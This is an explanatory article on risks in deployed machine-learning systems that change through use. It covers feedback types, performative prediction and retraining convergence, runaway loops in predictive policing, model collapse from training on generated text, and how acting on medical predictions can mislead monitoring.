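# Risks from human-machine interaction in deployed machine-learning systems that adapt

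## What makes a deployed machine-learning system adaptive?

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to estimate which patients will need a bed, and video sites use them to pick what plays next. Chatbots and coding assistants are machine-learning systems too. Developers usually test a system before release. Some systems stay the same after that, but others keep changing because their developers retrain them on data gathered from use, adjust them according to how users react, or give them a memory that carries notes from one conversation into the next. An adaptive system is a deployed system whose behavior changes through use, by updates to its parameters, memory, instructions or tools. The people around it also change, partly because of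 the system.

### Models, training and release

A machine-learning system is built around a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this process for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Pre-training on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model, in part by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Next, developers combine the model with other components to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts several models, including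 GPT-5, behind a chat interface and adds web access and other software. Deployment means making the system available for its intended use.

After deployment, developers collect user feedback, track performance and update the system, often by fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, more specific set of data) or by connecting the model to a database of recent facts. Neither method requires repeating pre-training. Retraining, which here means fitting the whole model again on newer data and deploying the result, is often practical for the smaller predictive models common in hospitals and banks.

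### States, actions and rewards

Much of the language for describing systems that change through use comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper for policymakers, explains the main terms with an imaginary video app. The app plays a video when the user opens it, then plays another each time the user skips or finishes one. The software that picks the videos is the agent, and playing a particular video is an action. The agent picks on the basis of an observation, which here is the list of videos this user has finished or skipped. The observation gives the agent information about the state, which is the condition of the environment at that moment. In the standard mathematical treatment, the state includes everything needed to predict what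 happens next. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

A designer could write the policy by hand: always play a recent video on the topic this user finishes most often. The user may get bored, though, and will never come across an unfamiliar topic that would have appealed. With reinforcement learning the designer picks a reward instead, such as minutes watched, and leaves the policy to an algorithm. The algorithm tries out recommendations, records the minutes, and adjusts the policy's parameters toward whatever earned more. The quantity it tries to make large is a sum over time:

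r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and H is the time horizon, the number of steps ahead that the sum covers. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Changing the horizon can change behavior even when the reward stays the same. In the white paper's driving example, a car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel.

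Ordinary prediction, or supervised learning, is the special case of reinforcement learning in which the horizon is a single step and the reward is accuracy. The model's outputs don't affect the next case. This description fits a contest on a fixed dataset, but it often fits a deployed model poorly. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that once people deploy a predictive model toward some goal and keep updating it with new data, the concerns of reinforcement learning apply to it, even if no engineer used a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

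### Control, behavior and exogenous feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback in such systems: control, behavior and exogenous. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a thermostat. A plain thermostat uses control feedback when it reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off by a fixed rule. Behavior feedback occurs when a smart thermostat uses past readings to change its own rule, such as by heating more aggressively in winter. If the household then dresses differently and its other appliances draw more power, the conditions behind the thermostat's readings change in ways its design didn't specify, which is exogenous feedback.

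A dialogue agent goes through the same three loops, with more at stake. One example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, built on a language model with 175 billion parameters. When a user types a message, the state is the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits into the model's context window (the text the model can process at once). The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a reply token by token, and the user's answer then extends the conversation. The tenth reply may be quite unlike the first because the text before it is different, even though the parameters have not changed. This is control feedback, and a chatbot with fixed parameters has it in full.

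BlenderBot 3 also let people mark a reply as biased, inappropriate or lacking in context, and Meta intended to use those marks in later updates of the model. One person's complaint can then change the replies that other people receive months later. This is behavior feedback, because data from use changes the rule the system follows when it acts. Collecting such feedback is now routine. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) shows feedback forms in eBay's description generator, Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, and treats such feedback as part of how providers monitor and refine their products.

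Exogenous feedback passes through parts of the world that the system's designers did not model. Gilbert and colleagues point to the effects of dialogue agents on web search, content recommendation and the writing trades. For BlenderBot 3, they count Meta's plan to release data on the bot's performance to outside researchers as a constructive form of exogenous feedback. That example stretches the category a little, since Meta planned the release. Lambert and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a news recommender tuned to earn clicks may lead editors to write more attention-grabbing headlines. Its designers had taken the supply of articles as given. Whether feedback is exogenous therefore depends on what the designers chose to model. With a richer set of observations and a longer horizon, the system could in principle account for the editors in its own optimization, though Gilbert and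 colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice.

Behavior feedback can change a deployed model within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates its coding model Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interaction with the current version, turns users' responses into reward signals, updates the weights, runs the new version through a suite of tests and, if the results hold up, deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor works this quickly partly because training can depend on data from the current model. For its autocomplete model Tab, Cursor estimates how to improve the policy from suggestions that users accepted or ignored, and the estimate is valid only for suggestions that the current policy produced. Once the policy changes, Cursor has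 to release the new version to users to get the data for further training.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also classifies feedback loops, dividing them into five types by the part of the decision process that a decision affects. A single lending decision can set off all five by altering the applicant's creditworthiness, the credit score that stands in for it, whether the loan is repaid, which cases enter the next training set, and who applies for a loan. This division helps in tracing how a dataset became skewed, but the distinction between control, behavior and exogenous feedback is more useful for judging what a tester could have found out beforehand.

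### What can change after release, and what a test can examine

Four things can change once a system is in use: its parameters, its stored context, its users and the institutions around it.

The parameters are the easiest to examine. A tester has the exact parameters that will run on the first day and can try them on as many inputs as time allows. A developer can repeat the tests at every update, as Cursor does. But nobody can test next month's parameters at release, because the data that will determine them does not exist yet.

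Stored context is what the system has available at the time of use besides the current request, such as the operator's instructions, connected tools and databases, and persistent memory, which is information the system saves in one session and uses in later ones. Changes to stored context can alter the system's behavior even when its parameters stay the same. Testers can load sample instructions and memories, but not the memory a particular user will have built up after a year of daily conversation, and a system with many users will have many such memories.

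Changes in users' behavior are even harder to test for before deployment. A trial might include people for an afternoon or a few weeks, which is long enough to catch confusion and obvious misuse, but habits take longer to form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's outputs without enough scrutiny. A hospital might approve a diagnostic tool on the understanding that a doctor will check each result. If the doctor checks less carefully in the second year, more of the tool's mistakes will reach patients, even though the tool hasn't changed. Jackson and colleagues describe a version of this problem in engineering. They train Composer mostly in simulated coding environments and write, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

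Release tests are least informative about effects on institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of students, whose widespread use of AI is straining the validity of existing school and university assessments. This effect arises from the number of students using chatbots and from assessments designed before chatbots existed, so neither a single conversation nor a pilot with a few hundred volunteers would reproduce it.

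Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that evaluations before deployment take place mostly in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world dynamics. They also list insufficient research on feedback loops between people and AI systems as a gap. Their evidence comes from a literature review and three workshops with specialists, so it documents what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often problems occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before deployment do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Some of that gap is unrelated to adaptation, because old benchmarks and test questions that appeared in the training data would cause it even in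 a system that never changed.

### Shift from outside and shift the system caused

Distribution shift is a difference, from any cause, between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) uses hospital examples to separate the causes. An aging population changes the mix of patients without any model's involvement. A system that predicts which patients are urgent may change who comes to the hospital and when, but the same symptoms still point to the same illness. A model that predicts readmission, meaning a patient's return to the hospital soon after discharge, can also change the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. If the model flags a patient as high-risk, the hospital arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well, the useful warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The influence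 of a prediction on the outcome it predicts is called performativity.

The word "exogenous" is used in two conflicting ways. Writers on distribution shift call a change "exogenous" when the model did not cause it and "endogenous" when it did. Gilbert and colleagues use "exogenous feedback" for a change that the system did cause, in surroundings its designers had not modeled. The editors' clickbait therefore counts as both exogenous feedback and an endogenous shift.

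Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the two sources of shift into one equation. Let θ stand for the parameters of the deployed model. The data at time t then come from the distribution

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

D(θ) is the data that the world produces in response to the model, and Pₜ is a part that drifts for reasons unrelated to the model, such as seasons, market forces or policy changes. The weight αₜ ranges from 0, where the data depend entirely on the model, to 1, where all the change comes from outside. Lee and Zrnic expect real cases to fall in between. Their equation simplifies by adding the two parts together, but in a hospital they may well interact, as when an aging population makes follow-up care less effective.

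The cause of a shift matters when someone tries to correct for it. After a change from outside, newer records describe the world better than older ones, and deploying a model fitted to them does not cause a further shift. If the model caused the change, the newer records describe the world as it was under that model, and deploying a new one changes the world again. A monitoring team receives records that reflect both kinds of change without distinguishing them, so the team cannot identify the cause from a drop in accuracy alone.

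### Where the risk lies

In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) include this kind of risk in a general classification. They call it emergent behavior risk, which comes from novel behavior that a system acquires after deployment, through continual learning or through self-organization among several systems. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn from its exchanges with Twitter users, which picked up racist behavior and conspiracy theories within twenty-four hours of going online. They add that the danger depends on the task. A chatbot can do much more harm with the behavior it acquires than a program that only picks out names in a text.

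The term "adaptive" covers only models that update in place as data arrive. Systems that developers continuously retrain are classified as static in a footnote. This distinction is hard to defend for the risks discussed here, because a model retrained every week on data it influenced can drift substantially, even if each version was fixed while it ran. Changes in users or institutions also don't make a system adaptive under this definition unless the system's own behavior changes.

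A deeper disagreement concerns how Tan and colleagues classify risks. They treat emergent behavior as a "first-order" risk, one that arises from choices in conception, design and implementation. Harms to safety, privacy or fairness are "second-order" risks, which result from first-order failures in real-world use. They expect that fixing the first-order problems will naturally reduce the second-order ones. The chatbot Tay supports their view. Its ability to learn from anyone on Twitter was a visible design flaw, and a test with a few hostile users might have exposed it before release.

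The readmission model is harder to call a design failure. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who knows that high-risk people get extra follow-up care and so exaggerates symptoms at the discharge interview. The model may have been accurate when it was released, and the patient is acting sensibly, but the predictions still get worse and care may go to the wrong people. Calling this a design failure means holding the designers responsible for foreseeing how patients would respond, which requires examining more than the system alone.

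The central claim is that examining a system at release cannot settle how likely some harms are, because their likelihood depends on later interactions between the system and its deployment context (the people, institution, task, incentives and other systems around it). This goes beyond the familiar point that risk depends on use. Tan and colleagues remark that an image classifier is more dangerous when it helps diagnose melanoma than when it identifies Lego bricks, but an examiner who knows about the clinic can test the classifier on pictures of moles. Knowing the intended use is not enough when the use will change. Two copies of a chatbot that are identical at release can come to behave differently because they interacted with different people. The claim also covers a chatbot whose parameters never change, if its users or their institutions adjust to it, and Gilbert and colleagues make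 a similar point about dialogue agents that are "technically static". Release tests remain useful for much else, since the claim concerns only some risks. How large a share of all risks these make up is an empirical question.

### The cost of standing still

One response would be to freeze a system at release, so that people use the same version the testers examined. This removes behavior feedback, but users and institutions can still change. Freezing also adds a risk, because the world comes to differ from the data the model was fitted to.

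*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* measures how retraining affects a model that predicts whether a child in the emergency department will be admitted. It uses the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted child above a randomly chosen child who went home; guessing gives 0.5. From 2019 to 2024, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 without retraining, but only from 0.851 to 0.838 with weekly retraining. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual admission rates, suffered more without retraining. The frozen model's calibration error rose from 2.73 to 10.6, while the weekly retrained model's error fell from 2.47 to 1.78. After 2022, the frozen model also increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated as higher-risk. Retraining every two weeks or every month worked about as well as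 retraining every week.

Retraining does not always stop a model's performance from declining. In a fraud-detection benchmark, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed models over four successive periods. The static model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were right, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the static one but still declined. Other models have shown little decline over the periods tested, even without retraining. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compared an original model, a retrained one and an incrementally updated one on data from 2023, and found similar results for all three. However, resistance rates had been fairly stable, so there was little change for the updated models to learn, and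 one year is a short test.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that this much-cited figure is not an estimate of the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and recommends retraining only after someone has investigated the cause of a decline. Investigating first matters most where the system itself may have caused the decline. The emergency-department study was a five-year simulation on past records, so no clinician acted on the predictions, and the retrained versions learned from admissions the model had not influenced. In a hospital that uses such a model, its predictions may influence the admissions on which it is later retrained.

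## What happens when a system is retrained on data it has influenced?

When a model is retrained on records that its own predictions have influenced, those predictions can stabilize, oscillate, or become less and less useful. The outcome depends mostly on how strongly people respond to the predictions and on whether some of the data is unaffected by the model.

The problem is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey, *Performative Prediction*, that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(p) be the outcome after a forecaster publishes p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change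 in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then its graph must somewhere meet the line where outcome equals forecast, and a forecast at that point will be correct after it is published. The proof doesn't show how to find that point or whether the outcome there is good.

### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought this idea into machine learning in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. Its central concept is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. If a bank uses a model to set interest rates, changing the model's parameters changes the rates people pay, which changes the pattern of defaults. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

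Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a number for how badly model θ does on case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because the model makes the predictions and also shapes the cases that decide whether they were right. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produced. Retraining follows the rule

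θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

and a stable model is one that this rule returns unchanged.

A bank can check stability by fitting a new model to its existing records and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Optimality is much harder to check, because the records don't show what data another model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because no other model does better on the existing data, though one might do better if it were deployed.

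### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that, plotted against the parameters, it forms a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. It must also be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move: changing the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution by at most ε. The yardstick for that shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to carry probability to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining converges if

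ε < γ/β

If two versions of a model have parameters one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. When the loss has curvature γ, that change moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. Retraining takes each version to its new minimum, so after one round the two are at most εβ/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the model closer to the same parameters, wherever it started.

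Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. If the loss has no curvature, even a slight influence on the data can make the parameters swing between −1 and 1 forever. Sudden jumps in people's behavior can also prevent convergence. One of the paper's examples can be applied to a traffic app. Suppose drivers jam a road whenever the app puts the chance of a jam at one half or less, and avoid the road otherwise. If the app starts by predicting 0 and retrains only on the latest data, its predictions will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

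Jumps like this are common because institutions often act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Earlier research on public schools in Wisconsin found that the likelihood of graduation jumps at such a cutoff. The convergence theorem doesn't cover such cases. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated lending market whose starting population came from real credit records. But they calculated the applicants' reactions from a formula, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics and provides no evidence about how borrowers behave.

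### Why the lowest loss can go to a model that steers people

Even when retraining converges, it may not reach the model with the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) recasts as a loan. Borrowers belong to one of two groups, X = +1 or X = −1, and each repays with probability

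½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the underlying difference between the groups, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The model predicts a repayment probability of ½ + θX, so a larger θ widens the gap between the groups' predictions. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling, as could happen if a favorable score brought a lower interest rate. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

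Retraining matches the predictions to the repayment rates in the latest data, so with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and tends to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333.

| Model | Predicted repayment, group +1 | Actual repayment, group +1 | Actual repayment, group −1 | Loss on the stable model's data | Loss once deployed |
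|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.194 | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts both groups' repayment rates exactly. The optimal model overstates group +1's rate by almost seven percentage points and understates group −1's by as much, yet its loss is lower. Outcomes are hardest to predict when the repayment rate is 50%, and the exaggerated predictions push both groups' rates further from 50%. In group −1, they do this by causing more people to default, which makes that group's outcomes easier for the lender to predict.

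Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk. Learning fits the model to existing data, and steering moves people toward data that are easier to fit. In this example, switching from the stable to the optimal model raises the loss by 0.007 on existing data, and the resulting change in borrowers then lowers it by 0.011. An analyst who had only the stable model's records would therefore reject the optimal model. Borrowers in group −1 would be better off as a result, because the optimal model is optimal only in prediction error.

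The gap between the stable model and the optimal model shrinks as the model's influence on the data weakens. For strongly convex losses, Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, ε limits how strongly the model influences the data, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. When the influence is strong, the bound is too loose to guarantee that the two are close.

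### Predictive policing

Predictive policing brought retraining loops to wide attention. PredPol, a program used in Los Angeles and other American cities, adapted its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded incident raised the predicted crime rate in its area, and the increase faded over time. Departments sent officers to the areas with the highest predictions, and whatever the officers found there went into the training data, which did not include unrecorded crime.

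In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland used PredPol to look for drug crime. They estimated where drug users lived from public health surveys, and found that the program would keep sending officers back to the same neighborhoods, out of proportion to the drug use there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained why with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day goes as follows:

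1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that color.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. After a discovery, the officer adds another ball of the same color. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

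Suppose both areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls settles at a random value whose odds depend on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If it started with one of each, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The officer could end up spending 80% of the time in A and see nothing in the records to suggest a mistake.

The result is worse if the crime rates differ even slightly. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, a fair division would send the officer to B on about 52% of days. In the urn model, B's share is certain to approach 100%. B gains balls slightly faster, so the officer visits B more often and adds still more balls. The records from A can't correct this, because the officer adds to them less and less often.

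Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and their estimated rates of daily drug use were 3.69 and 2.82. In proportion to drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them. The researchers also ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's prediction model, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right division.

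Real departments also receive calls from residents, which come in whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derived an equation for an urn that takes both kinds of record. With equal weight on each, the calls prevent a runaway error, though the first Oakland area's long-run share is still about 60%, against the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. In the simulation of PredPol, the feedback problem seemed to persist even with many reported incidents.

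The proposed correction is to discard some of the records. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department drops each crime they discover in A with a probability of 90%, and each one in B with a probability of 10%. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Over 100 days, officers will record about nine crimes in A and one in B. About 0.9 remain for each area after the correction, which correctly shows the areas as equal. In effect, the method measures crimes per visit instead of total crimes. Survey statisticians use a similar weighting when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. A department could filter the records before entering them, without changing PredPol itself. In the simulations, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the correct values.

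Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more aggressively in one area, they will record more of the crime there per visit, and the filter will not remove that difference.

### How well the policing evidence holds up

Much of this evidence comes from simulation, and the main field experiment was more reassuring. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, point out that the trial compared arrests on the two kinds of day. It did not measure where patrols would concentrate after long use, so it does not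 settle whether a feedback loop develops.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with the method it replaced, hot spots policing, which earlier work had not done. In hot spots policing, departments use simple statistics to find areas with a lot of recorded crime and send officers there. Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased method over a longer run. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of White neighborhoods, contrary to the usual expectation. The direction of the loop seems to depend on the city and its records, which is a good reason not to assume the Oakland result holds elsewhere.

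Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Police forces now use other kinds of software. Agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area are buying data-analysis programs from Peregrine, a company linked to Palantir, and critics fear the programs will lead to more racial profiling (Firstenberg 2026, *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software*). According to a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, quoted in Techdirt's *predictive policing* archive, US Border Patrol units analyze people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime.

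These newer uses differ from PredPol's daily map of patrol areas, and neither report describes automatic retraining. The same fault could still arise if an agency trained a model on what officers found during such stops, because the data would cover only the people the agency had chosen to stop.

### Signals that do not depend on the model

Residents' calls kept the urn close to the right answer because they did not depend on where the officer went. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) generalizes this observation. The earlier theorem required the model's influence to be small, but Hardt's result allows it to be large as long as part of the outcome, called the stable signal, is independent of the model.

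Hardt's example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Let s be the video's quality and f the prediction. The site displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so actual watch time is a·s + b·f, where a is the weight of quality and b is the strength of the feedback. When the site retrains, it minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of d times the squared prediction, which pulls predictions toward zero. Each retraining then gives

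f(t+1) = (a·s + b·f(t)) / (1 + d)

and the sequence converges whenever b is smaller in size than 1 + d.

Suppose a·s = 1 and b = 1.5, so that the model's influence outweighs quality, and the first prediction is 0. Without a penalty (d = 0), the predictions go to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.13 and grow without limit. With d = 1, they go to 0.5, 0.88, 1.16 and 1.37 and tend to 2. Engineers normally add such a penalty, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it keeps the feedback loop under control.

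However, the settled prediction is too low. When the site predicts 2, people watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. Because of the penalty, the model permanently predicts half the actual watch time. It still ranks the videos correctly when a, b and d are the same for every video, because the predictions are then proportional to quality. Hardt states that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal but not its size. This may be enough for a site that only needs to put videos in order, but a bank that sets interest rates from predicted default rates needs the numbers themselves to be accurate.

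Retraining can also get the ranking wrong when feedback varies from item to item. Hardt extends the formula to this case, and each prediction settles at its own a·s/(1 + d − b). Suppose one video has a·s = 1 and weak feedback (b = 0.5), while another has a·s = 0.8 and strong feedback (b = 1.2), perhaps because its thumbnail does well in a prominent position. With d = 1, retraining converges to 0.67 for the better video and 1 for the worse one, so the worse video ranks higher.

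Convergence can also be slow. Hardt describes a platform where a click is 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to quality, and notes that repeated retraining will still settle on quality "eventually". In the formula with b = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes about 22 rounds. With weekly retraining, that takes about five months, during which the recommendations are skewed.

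A developer monitoring a system could in principle calculate b, the strength of the loop, after two rounds of retraining. Three successive versions of the model are enough because the ratio between one change and the next depends only on b and the known penalty. In the example with d = 1, the first two changes are 0.5 and 0.375. Their ratio is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + d recovers b = 1.5. The method fails when the outside world drifts at the same time, as Lee and Zrnic expect it usually will.

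A signal can be untrustworthy even if the model didn't cause it. Semsar and colleagues describe earlier work on Bogotá that used simulated crimes and real differences in how often victims report crimes. Two prediction methods identified too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report, whatever the true amount of crime. Residents' calls are a stable signal in Hardt's sense. Retraining on them would converge to the pattern of reporting, including its gaps.

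### Stability without assumptions about people

The theorems so far assume that people respond in a limited or regular way. Farina and Perdomo drop this assumption by using online learning algorithms, which update a model after each new piece of data. The regret of such an algorithm is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks toward zero. Such algorithms exist for many standard losses, and their guarantees hold even if an opponent picks each new piece of data after seeing the current model. People's reactions can't be worse than the choices of such an opponent, so the guarantees hold however people react.

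Farina and Perdomo show that if a developer runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T versions at random for each prediction, the mixture is stable to within the algorithm's regret divided by T. In the traffic example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest is enough. Starting from 0, the predictions go to 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and approach the optimum, 1/2. The same argument works when several companies' models influence the same people, and when people react to the whole history of past models.

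Without the random choice between versions, a stable model may not exist, as in the traffic example. Even where one exists, there may be no known efficient way to find it. But few institutions would want to use the mixture as it stands, because it means scoring some of today's loan applicants with a model from several years ago, and two identical applicants could get different answers.

Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem explains why common learning methods "prevent runaway feedback loops". This is true in the narrow sense of stability, which means that no single fixed model would have done better on the data that actually arose. Stability doesn't limit what those data look like. A police department that sends all its patrols to one area could satisfy the definition, since the model predicts the department's own records well. They also note that in the worst cases stable solutions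 have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open when stable and optimal models coincide.

### Training on text that models wrote

Language models are subject to a version of the same loop, because the text they produce ends up on the web and in later training sets. Researchers fear this will lead to model collapse, in which successive generations of models lose the rarer parts of the original distribution, such as unusual words and minority views. If a rare phrase does not appear in one generation's output, it is missing from the next generation's training data, and later generations have no examples from which to relearn it.

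Fresh human text pulls a model back toward the human distribution when it is retrained partly on its own output. In Hardt's analysis, if a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is human text, the difference between the model and the human distribution is multiplied by λ every round. With 90% generated text, 22 rounds remove about nine tenths of the difference. Developers often keep their old data, however, which makes the recovery much slower. If 10% of each new batch is human text and all the batches accumulate in one pool, the difference shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1) after t rounds, so removing nine tenths of it would take on the order of ten billion rounds. If half of each batch were human text, it would take about a hundred.

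Hardt's equations assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out the chance loss of rare phrases that drives collapse. In these equations, a model trained only on its own output does not change. The result also depends on developers being able to identify which text humans wrote, which becomes harder as more of the web comes from models.

### What a stable model can get wrong

Perdomo's solo 2025 paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to Morgenstern's old question. It proves that a learner can efficiently find predictions that stay calibrated, or in line with actual rates, after publication, however outcomes respond to them. It also shows that such predictions can be worthless. For example, a school might predict that every student has a 50% chance of graduating, offer them all the same modest help, and see half of them graduate. The prediction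 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one student from another. In Perdomo's extreme case, the predictions pass every test of calibration, so a monitoring team that checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, yet they explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest performative risk of any model in the comparison.

More accurate predictions would not necessarily help the students. If the school predicted success for some and failure for others, and this led the students to perform as predicted, the predictions would be much more accurate but the second group would be much worse off. Perdomo points out that designers can put the outcome they want into the loss, for instance by rewarding graduation instead of correct prediction. Someone then has to decide which outcomes count, and that decision can't be derived from theorems about retraining.

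A model trained to meet a fairness standard can violate it after deployment because the population shifts in response, according to work by Mishler and Dalmasso described in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey also covers a lending model by Liu and colleagues, in which a policy meant to help a disadvantaged group can harm it in the long run. In the lending model, credit scores change after each decision, and a borrower who can't repay a loan ends up with a lower score than before.

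The convergence results depend on how people respond to a model, which the theorems take as given, so whether they apply to a particular bank or police force depends on the people there. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, which is doubtful once applicants have learned how the model works. An institution can find out more by sometimes ignoring its predictions. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer sent to a random area each day would learn both crime rates correctly, but on those days the department would have to give up the targeting it bought the software for.

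## How can acting on medical predictions harm patients and mislead monitoring?

A hospital that uses a model to predict deaths hopes to prevent some of them. If it succeeds, fewer patients die than the model predicted, and the model looks inaccurate. If doctors instead withhold treatment from patients the model predicts will die, more of those patients may die, which makes the model look accurate. A team that monitors only accuracy can therefore conclude that a model is working well when its use is harming patients.

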